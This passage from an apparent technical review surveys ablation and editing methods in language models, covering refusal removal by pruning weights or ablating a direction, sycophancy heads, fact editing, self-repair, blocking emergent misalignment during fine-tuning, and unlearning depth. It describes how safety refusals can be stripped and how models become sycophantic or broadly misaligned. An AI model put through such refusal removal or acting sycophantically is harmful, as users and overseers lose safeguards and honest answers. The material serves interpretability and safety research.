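Li and Subramani also ran the test on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and blocks. Features therefore showed no advantage over neurons. This is one of the better-matched comparisons between the two, because the feature sets did about as much damage to their own tasks as the neuron sets did. Li and Subramani call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model and one family of SAEs.

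The poor result for components mostly concerns MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each. With one of the two estimation methods, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the sets in the two Gemma models, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about attention heads. In one exception to the poor result, zeroing the components that were in the addition set but not in another task's set removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

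Different examples of the same task relied on largely different neurons, so ablating a fixed set might leave the behavior intact on some inputs. Using the first estimation method, the neurons in a task's set made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. SAE features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

### Separating refusal from general ability

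Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied refusal in Llama-2 chat models at two scales, single weights and directions. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry in a weight matrix, which is only one of an ordinary neuron's many connections. They use "rank" for a direction in a weight matrix's output, so removing a rank is directional ablation applied to that matrix.

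The first test ranked weights and directions only by their importance for refusing harmful requests. The unedited 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 0.58 on six benchmarks. Removing the top-ranked weights lowered accuracy to about 0.35, and removing just the top-ranked direction out of 4,096 lowered it to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the benchmarks offer two options per question and three offer four. The model stopped refusing, but it also lost nearly all the ability the benchmarks measure.

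When Wei and colleagues excluded from the edit any weights or directions that were also important for following ordinary instructions, accuracy stayed above 0.5 for weights and at 0.58 for directions, while refusal still fell sharply. The exclusion preserved at least 0.15 of accuracy for weights and 0.20 for directions. Switching from weights to directions changed accuracy by only 0.03 before the exclusion and less than 0.08 after it. Even that small difference isn't a fair comparison, because the direction edit left more refusals in place in normal use. In this experiment, separating refusal from other behaviors mattered more than whether the edit targeted weights or directions.

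A simplified example shows how removing a single direction can do so much harm. Suppose activations average (10, 3) on refusals and (10, 0) on ordinary answers. The first coordinate is a general feature the model needs for all text, and the second carries refusal. Refusals are largest along (10, 3), which is about (0.96, 0.29) when scaled to length 1. By the squared-cosine rule, removing this direction removes 92% of the general feature's squared length but only 8% of the refusal feature's. The difference between the two averages is (0, 3), and removing that direction instead removes all of the refusal feature and none of the general one.

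This may be why Arditi and colleagues could also remove one direction and barely change general benchmark scores. They computed that direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which provides some of this separation by cancelling what the two sets share on average.

Wei and colleagues also tried ablating whole attention heads. They chose heads by how well a classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using each head's activations. More than half of the heads allowed over 95% accuracy, so the score did little to identify the heads responsible for refusal. At the same level of general accuracy, ablating the top-scoring heads consistently removed less refusal than ablating the separated weights did. Few comparisons match the damage to general ability in this way, but the researchers did not exclude heads needed for that ability. The result could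 therefore reflect how they chose the heads as much as the size of a head.

Refusal was harder to separate from ordinary instruction-following in attention layers than in MLP layers, because the weights important for each overlapped more there, as did the directions. All of these results come from two Llama-2 models, and the benchmarks would not detect subtler changes like the shift toward optimism in stock forecasts.

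### Bias and sycophancy

Work on demographic bias also suggests that how features are chosen matters, even when the kind of unit ablated stays the same. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether ablating SAE features in Gemma 2 9B could reduce stereotypes without harming the model's ability to recognize demographic groups. This is a demanding test because recognition is so closely related to stereotyping. Features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's accuracy at recognizing names. For bias about education, features chosen by correlation worked better.

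Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user, for example by giving up a correct answer when the user objects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated attention heads to see which ones support each of three types of sycophancy. In one layer, several types shared the two most influential heads. Of 96 heads tested across six layers, 26 were selective for one type, disrupting it more than 1.5 times as much as the others, and none were selective for either of the other two. Head ablation might therefore be a reasonable way to target that type but not the others.

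The head most specific to sycophancy, and so the best candidate for selective removal, had a specificity ratio of 13 to 23. Its attention pattern didn't stand out, so the researchers found it only by ablating it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) combines component selection with subspace editing by shifting activations inside selected heads. In the earlier table of components and directions, this means editing single cells rather than deleting a row or a column. In a Gemma 3 model, the 32 heads whose activations best revealed sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees and the model starts to give in. Heads with little information about sycophancy spread their attention more evenly.

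The paper suggests that steering these heads works because they carry the user's objection to the tokens where the model writes its next answer. MLP layers and the residual stream mostly process information that has already reached a given token. If this explanation is right, the best place to intervene depends on how the behavior arises. Sycophancy requires the model to move information across a conversation, while the gender bias in the biographies came largely from single words.

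## What does knowledge editing show about removing facts?

Facts are harder to remove than refusal because a model stores many of them, and deleting one should leave similar facts intact. Researchers first edited individual neurons, then changed a weight matrix along one direction, and now also edit single features within neurons' output weights. They designed many of these methods to replace a fact rather than delete it, but both kinds of edit can unintentionally change other facts in the same way.

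### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in the MLP neurons of BERT. They gave the model sentences like "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of "Dublin". For a neuron with activation a, the score is

a × (average slope of the probability as the activation rises from 0 to a).

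This score equals how much the model's output probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They then kept only neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to grammar or particular words.

Dai and colleagues selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because they adjusted the selection cutoff until the average fell between two and five. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

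Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen only for their high activation. The fact's neurons clearly matter, but zeroing them left most of the probability in place.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero, which permanently ablates them. The table shows how much perplexity rose.

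| Erased relation | Rise on that relation | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 107% | 1% |
| Country of citizenship | 37% | 4% |
| Occupation | 128% | 4% |
| Work location | 141% | 10% |

By this measure the ablations were quite selective. But the last column pools all other relations, so it could hide serious damage to one of them. The removal was also partial. Perplexity on citizenship rose only from 28 to 38, so BERT still predicted it far better than it had predicted occupations before any edit, when perplexity was 2,279.

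Replacing facts was less successful. Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of about four neurons to favor a new answer, which became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases.

### How a rank-one edit spills over

A fact can also depend on a pattern of activity across all the neurons in a layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced a method based on this idea, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", form a key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under that key.

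*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes how ROME chooses the new entry. ROME records the key k* for the subject, then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when v* replaces the layer's output. Finally, it changes W so that k* retrieves v*.

Many matrices would do this. ROME picks the one that changes the values of a large reference set of keys as little as possible, in total squared error. Hu and colleagues give the full derivation. If C is the covariance matrix of the reference keys (without subtracting their mean), the best new matrix W′ satisfies

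(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

for some vector Λ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and requiring W′k* = v* gives

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The added matrix has rank one, which means that it adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, whatever the input. For another fact with key k, the value shifts by

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The other fact therefore receives the intended change multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the keys. The ratio is 1 for the edited fact and 0 for a fact that doesn't overlap with it.

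Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first varies more than the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key is k* = (2, 1) and another fact has the key k = (2.8, −1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), and the ratio is

(0.5 × 2.8 − 1) / (0.5 × 2 + 1) = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

If the edit changes the target's value by (10, −5), the other fact's value shifts by (2, −1), a ratio of 0.2. Without C, the ratio would be 4.6 / 5 = 0.92. The two keys are similar mainly because both have a high first coordinate. Many keys share this trait, and C⁻¹ gives that coordinate less weight.

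The formula also connects rank-one edits to ablation. If v* is zero, so that the edit deletes the value instead of replacing it, the new matrix is

W′ = W(I − k*uᵀ), with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

This projects the key k* out of the layer's neuron activations before W multiplies them. The projection is oblique, like LEACE's, and reduces to zeroing one neuron if k* lies on that neuron's axis and the neurons are uncorrelated.

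### What happens after many edits?

A shift of 20% may be too small to change an answer, but shifts from successive edits add up. After n edits, the total shift in an unrelated fact is

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ,

where δᵢ is the intended change in edit i and pᵢ is its ratio for that fact. If every ratio is 0.2 and all the intended changes are identical, five edits shift the unrelated fact by as much as one deliberate edit. If the changes are equally large but point in random directions, they partly cancel, and it takes about 25 edits. With a ratio of 0.02, the corresponding numbers are 50 and 2,500.

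Edited facts also interfere with one another. When 1,000 facts are edited in sequence, each edit can disrupt the earlier ones, so the first is exposed to interference from 999 later edits and the last to none.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap ratio for pairs drawn from 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B. Most ratios were close to zero, but a small share of pairs had very high ones, and every layer of every model had some overlap. Overlap was lower in larger models and higher in later layers.

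The most extreme pairs come from the first layer. In GPT-J, seven pairs had a ratio of 1.00 in both directions, including the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky paired with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 paired with Mac OS X 10.1. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer should therefore also change Bukovsky's to French.

Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to related knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the two names in each of the seven pairs end the same way. ROME takes the key from the subject's last token, and GPT-J's first MLP layer runs before attention has added any context, so two subjects that end in the same token have the same key there. The next-highest ratio in that layer was only 0.13. These pairs show that spillover can be total, but they are probably weak evidence about the middle layers, where edits are usually made.

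Repeated editing fails in practice. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models degraded severely after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once across several layers. In their own test on GPT-J, repeated ROME edits steadily lowered the model's confidence in unrelated facts until it forgot them.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason for this failure. Their formula makes that plausible, since without overlap there would be no spillover within the edited layer, but they didn't test whether the facts with the most overlap were forgotten first. They also expect the interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits. However, the ratios they measured average about zero, which means much of the interference could cancel out unless the edits are related.

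### Confining edits to unused directions

AlphaEdit, introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), tries to prevent spillover onto a chosen set of facts. It collects their keys in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that none of these keys use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of zero or nearly zero. If P is the projection onto those directions, AlphaEdit allows only changes to W of the form ΔP. Because PK₀ = 0,

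(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the protected facts keep their values however large the edit is. When there are many rounds of editing, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to facts from earlier rounds.

Suppose keys have three coordinates and every protected key has zero in the third. An edit to the key (3, 0, 4) can then use only the third coordinate. The simplest such edit gives a key with third coordinate k₃ a ratio of k₃/4. The ratio is 0 for protected facts and 1 for the edited fact, but a fact outside the protected set with the key (1, 1, 2) has a ratio of 0.5.

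In this example, if the protected keys used all three coordinates, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Protecting more facts leaves fewer directions for new ones, especially if the keys are in superposition.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits per model, replacing true facts with false ones. Specificity measures whether the model still handles similar facts about other subjects correctly.

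| Model | Edits that worked | Edits that worked on paraphrases | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 66.1% |

These figures match the original ones closely. Llama lost 20 points of specificity, so the guarantee doesn't extend to all the knowledge one would want to keep. It covers only the sampled keys, and neighboring facts are the most likely to overlap with an edit. On a second dataset, whose control questions are less closely related to the edited facts, specificity didn't fall in any of the three models.

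AlphaEdit is still a large improvement on naive fine-tuning. In the ROME paper, fine-tuning GPT-J on each new fact worked every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighboring subjects wrong.

When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, performance held up to about 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced general ability and changed how models refuse requests. On newer model families, including Gemma 2 and Phi-3, AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven, partly because their architectures don't meet the method's assumptions.

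### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, a form of interchange intervention. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model could no longer answer correctly. In one example, the probability the model gave to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle dropped from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at one token. If the answer recovered, those activations carried information about the fact. The layers with the strongest average effect across many facts were also the ones where edits worked best.

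*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one in several layers. Many traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing these facts in the usual range still worked.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At ROME's default layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

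These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Still, the high scores show that an edit can succeed in almost any layer, including those where tracing finds little of the fact. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and measures of success.

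The experiments also included variants of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was most informative for a variant designed to resemble it, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer after noise is added to the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation later in 2023, in their paper on misleading DAS directions. A rank-one edit can write a new signal along a direction that affects the output, even if the edited layer didn't originally supply the fact. If so, a successful edit may override a fact without removing it from wherever the model stores it.

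Researchers often skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tested edits to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME to the layer that a software library sets by default. This is reasonable if the goal is to change an answer, but deleting a fact may still require finding where it is stored.

### Editing features inside neurons

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that removes a whole concept, such as Harry Potter, instead of editing its facts one by one. PISCES uses SAE features to change the model's weights, rather than clamping the features while the model runs.

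PISCES uses an SAE trained on an MLP layer's outputs to break down the fixed vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream into features. To find the features for a concept, it checks which words each feature makes more or less likely. A feature that promotes "Greek", "Greece" and similar tokens would count as a feature for Greek culture, while one that promotes "Italians", "Americans" and "Greece" would not, because it covers nationalities in general.

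PISCES then edits only the neurons in which a chosen feature is strong, and changes only that feature's contribution to their output. This avoids the problem in the two-neuron example, where no choice of neurons could separate the two features.

The edit sets each chosen feature to a negative value rather than to zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched magnitudes from 4 to 50 times the feature's highest value in any neuron of that layer. As with strongly negative clamps, some of the effect may come from pushing the model away from the concept rather than from removing information about it.

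The experiments covered 11 concepts in two chat models, with 100 settings tried for each method. Similar topics for Harry Potter included *The Lord of the Rings*. All figures are percentages of the original model's accuracy. The relearning test involved fine-tuning the edited model on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. ELM, like RMU, is a fine-tuning method.

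| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
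| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

MEMIT, ELM and PISCES removed nearly the same amount of knowledge from Gemma, so their side effects are easy to compare. PISCES kept 84.1% of the model's accuracy on similar topics, while MEMIT kept only 38.0%. This fits the spillover account, because removing a concept with MEMIT takes many separate edits to closely related facts. MEMIT was also designed to replace facts, so this may not be the fairest test of it.

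PISCES's advantage over RMU is less certain. RMU removed less in Gemma and did somewhat more damage to similar topics, but the 95% confidence intervals for that damage overlap. In Llama, the two methods were practically tied on everything except relearning, where PISCES did much better.

Relearning scores are also hard to interpret when an edit damages the model. In Gemma, MEMIT and PISCES had almost the same score, but MEMIT had already reduced the model's MMLU accuracy by 43%, and a model that damaged may be worse at learning anything from new text. In Llama, where MEMIT did less harm, relearning restored all the removed knowledge.

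PISCES depends on having features that closely match the concept to be erased. Baseball and golf had such features and were easier to erase than uranium, which did not. MMLU accuracy tended to drop more for concepts that required editing more features, probably because each pass through the SAE adds a small reconstruction error.

### Knowledge left in the embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) retested PISCES on eight concepts and found that the result depends heavily on the form of the question. With settings chosen for open-ended questions, PISCES lowered Gemma's accuracy on the erased concepts from 62.0% to 14.0% when the model had to write the answer, but only from 74.2% to 66.8% when it had to pick one of four options. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 11.0% on written answers and from 86.2% to 76.0% on multiple choice, so both models had mostly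 stopped producing the facts but could still recognize them.

RMU looked better in this retest than in the original test. On open-ended questions, it lowered Gemma's accuracy on the concepts to 5.8%, further than PISCES did, but it also preserved less accuracy on similar topics (55.0%, against 60.2% for PISCES). It lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 41.5%.

Suslik and colleagues suspected that some of the surviving knowledge was in the token embeddings, which edits to MLP layers don't touch. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for example, may already indicate that the text is about Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of directions, each shared by only a small group of tokens. It identifies the directions specific to the concept and subtracts a multiple of their contribution from the relevant tokens' embeddings. This changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

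Editing only the embeddings reduced multiple-choice accuracy across 18 concepts from 73.3% to 49.4% in Gemma and from 84.4% to 45.8% in Llama. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on similar topics fell by only 3 points in Gemma and 7 in Llama.

As a control, Suslik and colleagues replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding, and accuracy fell only to 62.8% in Gemma and 69.6% in Llama. The average contains nothing specific to a token, so this replacement deletes everything the embeddings could reveal about the concept. EMBER's larger effect must come partly from something other than deletion. EMBER usually subtracts more than the whole contribution, and the extra subtraction probably strengthens the effect by pushing the embedding in the opposite direction. Its efficacy kept rising until the multiplier reached about 50.

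EMBER is meant to supplement other methods. The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concepts, before and after relearning. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features. SNMF finds groups of MLP neurons associated with the concept and projects the matching directions out of their weights, much as the permanent edit for refusal does.

| Method | Gemma, erased | Gemma, relearned | Llama, erased | Llama, relearned |
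|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43% | 56% | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 30% | 47% | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 33% | 55% | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29% | 42% | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 38% | 44% | 29% | 35% |

Accuracy after relearning was lower with EMBER in every comparison. Gemma, though, regained slightly more accuracy after RMU and EMBER together (17 points) than after RMU alone (13 points), so the benefit in Gemma came from removing more before relearning. Llama regained roughly half as much accuracy when EMBER was added to RMU.

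In Gemma, projecting out directions with SNMF without EMBER was no more selective than fine-tuning with RMU. The two methods lowered concept accuracy almost equally, to 43.7% and 43.4%, but SNMF left slightly lower accuracy on similar topics (69.9% against 72.4%) and on MMLU (48.4% against 50.3%).

SNMF held up better against relearning than RMU. In a test of five concepts in Llama, relearning raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2% after SNMF and from 23.0% to 67.9% after RMU. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods that first locate the knowledge and then edit it are inherently harder to reverse. If so, locating a fact may matter more for keeping it out of a model than for changing an answer, though these methods don't use causal tracing to locate it.

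Editing embeddings has side effects, mostly on words closely tied to the concept. After an edit to remove Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. After an edit to remove Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but produced repetitive text when asked to suggest a romantic movie. The edits apply only to English tokens, so they probably would not suppress the same knowledge when a user asks in another language.

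## Is the behavior deleted or only blocked?

An edit can damage other abilities, or it can remove too little, so that the behavior can return. An edit that removes too little can look selective. Suppose a model can retrieve a fact in two ways and an edit blocks only one. The edit does little other damage because it changed so little, and it looks effective if the test questions depend on the blocked way. Researchers call this suppression, and use "deletion" only if the model no longer represents the fact internally.

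### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a head or a layer, later layers often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a seven-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They used resample ablation on one layer at a time and tracked the logit of the model's top answer (the score the model converts into a probability). For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

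Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined

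self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablation improved the prediction.

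Some self-repair happens without any other component responding. Before computing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so this step scales up whatever remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the remainder grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure imprecise.

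Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to the logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this vary by prompt. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Self-repair doesn't protect every behavior. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which fits Xu's finding that ablating eleven of these heads reduced induction to zero.

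### Backups or counterweights?

Self-repair could come from backup parts that become active after an ablation, or from parts that were already counteracting the ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an apparent backup in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. One head adds 0.07 to the model's preference for the correct name when the model is intact, but 0.21 after the main heads are ablated. A developer who ablated only the heads that matter in the intact model would miss this one.

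Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most such parts are not backups. They studied four chat models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons, from λ = 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict:

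contribution = own + γλ.

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is absent. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to have switched on. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted contributions at values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

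This is good evidence that self-repair can be a side effect of normal processing, though it comes from one task and from parts chosen for their links to words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that self-repair in GPT-2 XL had several sources. Ablating ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the answer less than usual, 0.51 was the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 came from the final rescaling. Some of the 0.51 could also come from counterweights, because it includes every component outside the two groups of heads the study singled out.

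Later layers can also compensate when a direction is removed instead of a head. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without any edit. When they removed the previous layer's contribution, the next layer could instead write in the same direction as what was removed. This effect was strongest in early layers.

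The reversal is concentrated in certain directions. Along many of them, when a layer's input changes by one unit, the layer writes about one unit of the opposite sign. If the same holds for an edit, subtracting such a direction at one layer would cause the next layer to put it back. Projecting the direction out at every layer would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent compensation along other directions. Layer-by-layer reversal can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

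### Ablation during training

Ablating features at inference leaves any other route to the behavior available, whereas ablating them during fine-tuning lets the weights adapt to their absence. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares the two approaches on insecure code.

Unexpectedly, Enkhbayar found that models fine-tuned on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, almost as often as models fine-tuned on it without warnings (83.3%). The rate before fine-tuning was 16.7%. Enkhbayar then identified four SAE features that were more active when a model wrote insecure code. Setting these features to zero at run time left the rate at 88%, but holding them at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

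Enkhbayar's explanation is that the behavior is spread over many features and pathways, so the others compensate when four are zeroed. That is plausible, but only one side of the comparison received extra training. Repeating the fine-tuning with no features zeroed, or with four random ones zeroed, would show how much the choice of features mattered.

A rate of 0% is also weak evidence of deletion. A prompt telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to 0% too, without deleting anything. Enkhbayar didn't test whether the behavior could return after fine-tuning, and the experiments were limited to code and to models of up to three billion parameters.

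*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) did test whether a blocked behavior returns. The behavior was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give incorrect financial advice led to misaligned answers on 40% of unrelated test prompts.

To prevent this, they found 20 SAE features in layer 20 that could both cause and reduce the misalignment. They didn't hold these features at zero, but added a penalty to the training loss:

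λ × sum over the chosen features of max(0, z − z₀)².

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A feature that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9λ, and one that falls adds nothing. For features that misalignment makes less active, the penalty applies to falls instead of rises.

The strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing all layers after layer 20 cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and kept incoherence near its original level. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so the block was selective. Penalizing random features didn't produce the same reduction. Across penalty strengths, the method preserved more of the trained task than run-time steering did for a similar reduction in misalignment. This comparison of training-time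 and run-time interventions is better matched than Enkhbayar's.

With more epochs of training, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't stop it. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation eliminated it, so the new signal was already present at that layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a second set of features there that could steer the behavior, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. They conclude that training had produced other representations for the same behavior. Run-time ablation can fail because the model already has other ways to produce a behavior, but training can also create new ones.

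### Restoring unlearned content

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether unlearned content can be restored from a model's internal representations. They used 12 unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget one class, such as birds. They found SAE features specific to that class, moved those features in the unlearned model toward their values in the original model, and checked whether the remaining layers recognized the class again. The table gives the highest accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration at any of three layers.

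| Unlearning method | Birds | Gas pumps |
|---|---|---|
| EU-K | 0% | 0% |
| Bad-T | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| CF-K | 27.2% | 0.2% |
| SSD | 48.3% | 38.6% |
| Eight others | 87–100% | 82–100% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, deleted the class. Bad-T, CF-K and SSD were harder to reverse than most, and the other eight methods only suppressed the class. Those eight include ordinary fine-tuning, training on random labels, and even retraining a general pretrained model without any examples of the class. Jang and colleagues attribute the retraining result to features left over from pretraining.

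The retraining result could also mean that the test is too strong. It adds ten times the difference between the original and unlearned values, so it may push the classifier toward "bird" whether or not the unlearned model still represents birds. Because the restored values come from the original model, the test mainly shows whether later layers can still use those values. A method that reset the later layers would score 0% even if earlier layers still encoded the class.

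Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem in language models by copying activations the other way, from the unlearned model into the original. If the original can still give the answer, the copied activations must contain the fact. At each layer, the share erased is

(fall in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's activations) / (fall with activations from a model that never saw the fact),

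limited to the range from 0 to 1. A weighted average over layers gives the depth score. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained on the facts from models that had never seen them. The table gives the scores of eight methods, each at the setting that did best on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
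|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | imitate its own outputs, adjusted to avoid the target | 0.87 |
| AltPO | prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | avoid the original answers, with no reference model | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | prefer "I don't know" to the original answers | 0.69 |
| RMU | produce disrupted activations on the target | 0.67 |
| NPO | avoid the original answers, relative to a reference model | 0.62 |
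| GradDiff | predict the target badly and other text well | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold. The score also depends on the settings, since a higher learning rate raised NPO's to about 0.82. A high score isn't sufficient, because UNDIAL did very badly on tests of whether an outsider can tell that the facts were in the training data.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" mostly suppressed the facts. In one such model, the depth score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer. In another example, decoding each layer's activations directly into words suggested that a fact was 80% erased, but the depth score was only 0.21. The representation had changed enough to make the decoding unreliable, but the original model's later layers could still use it.

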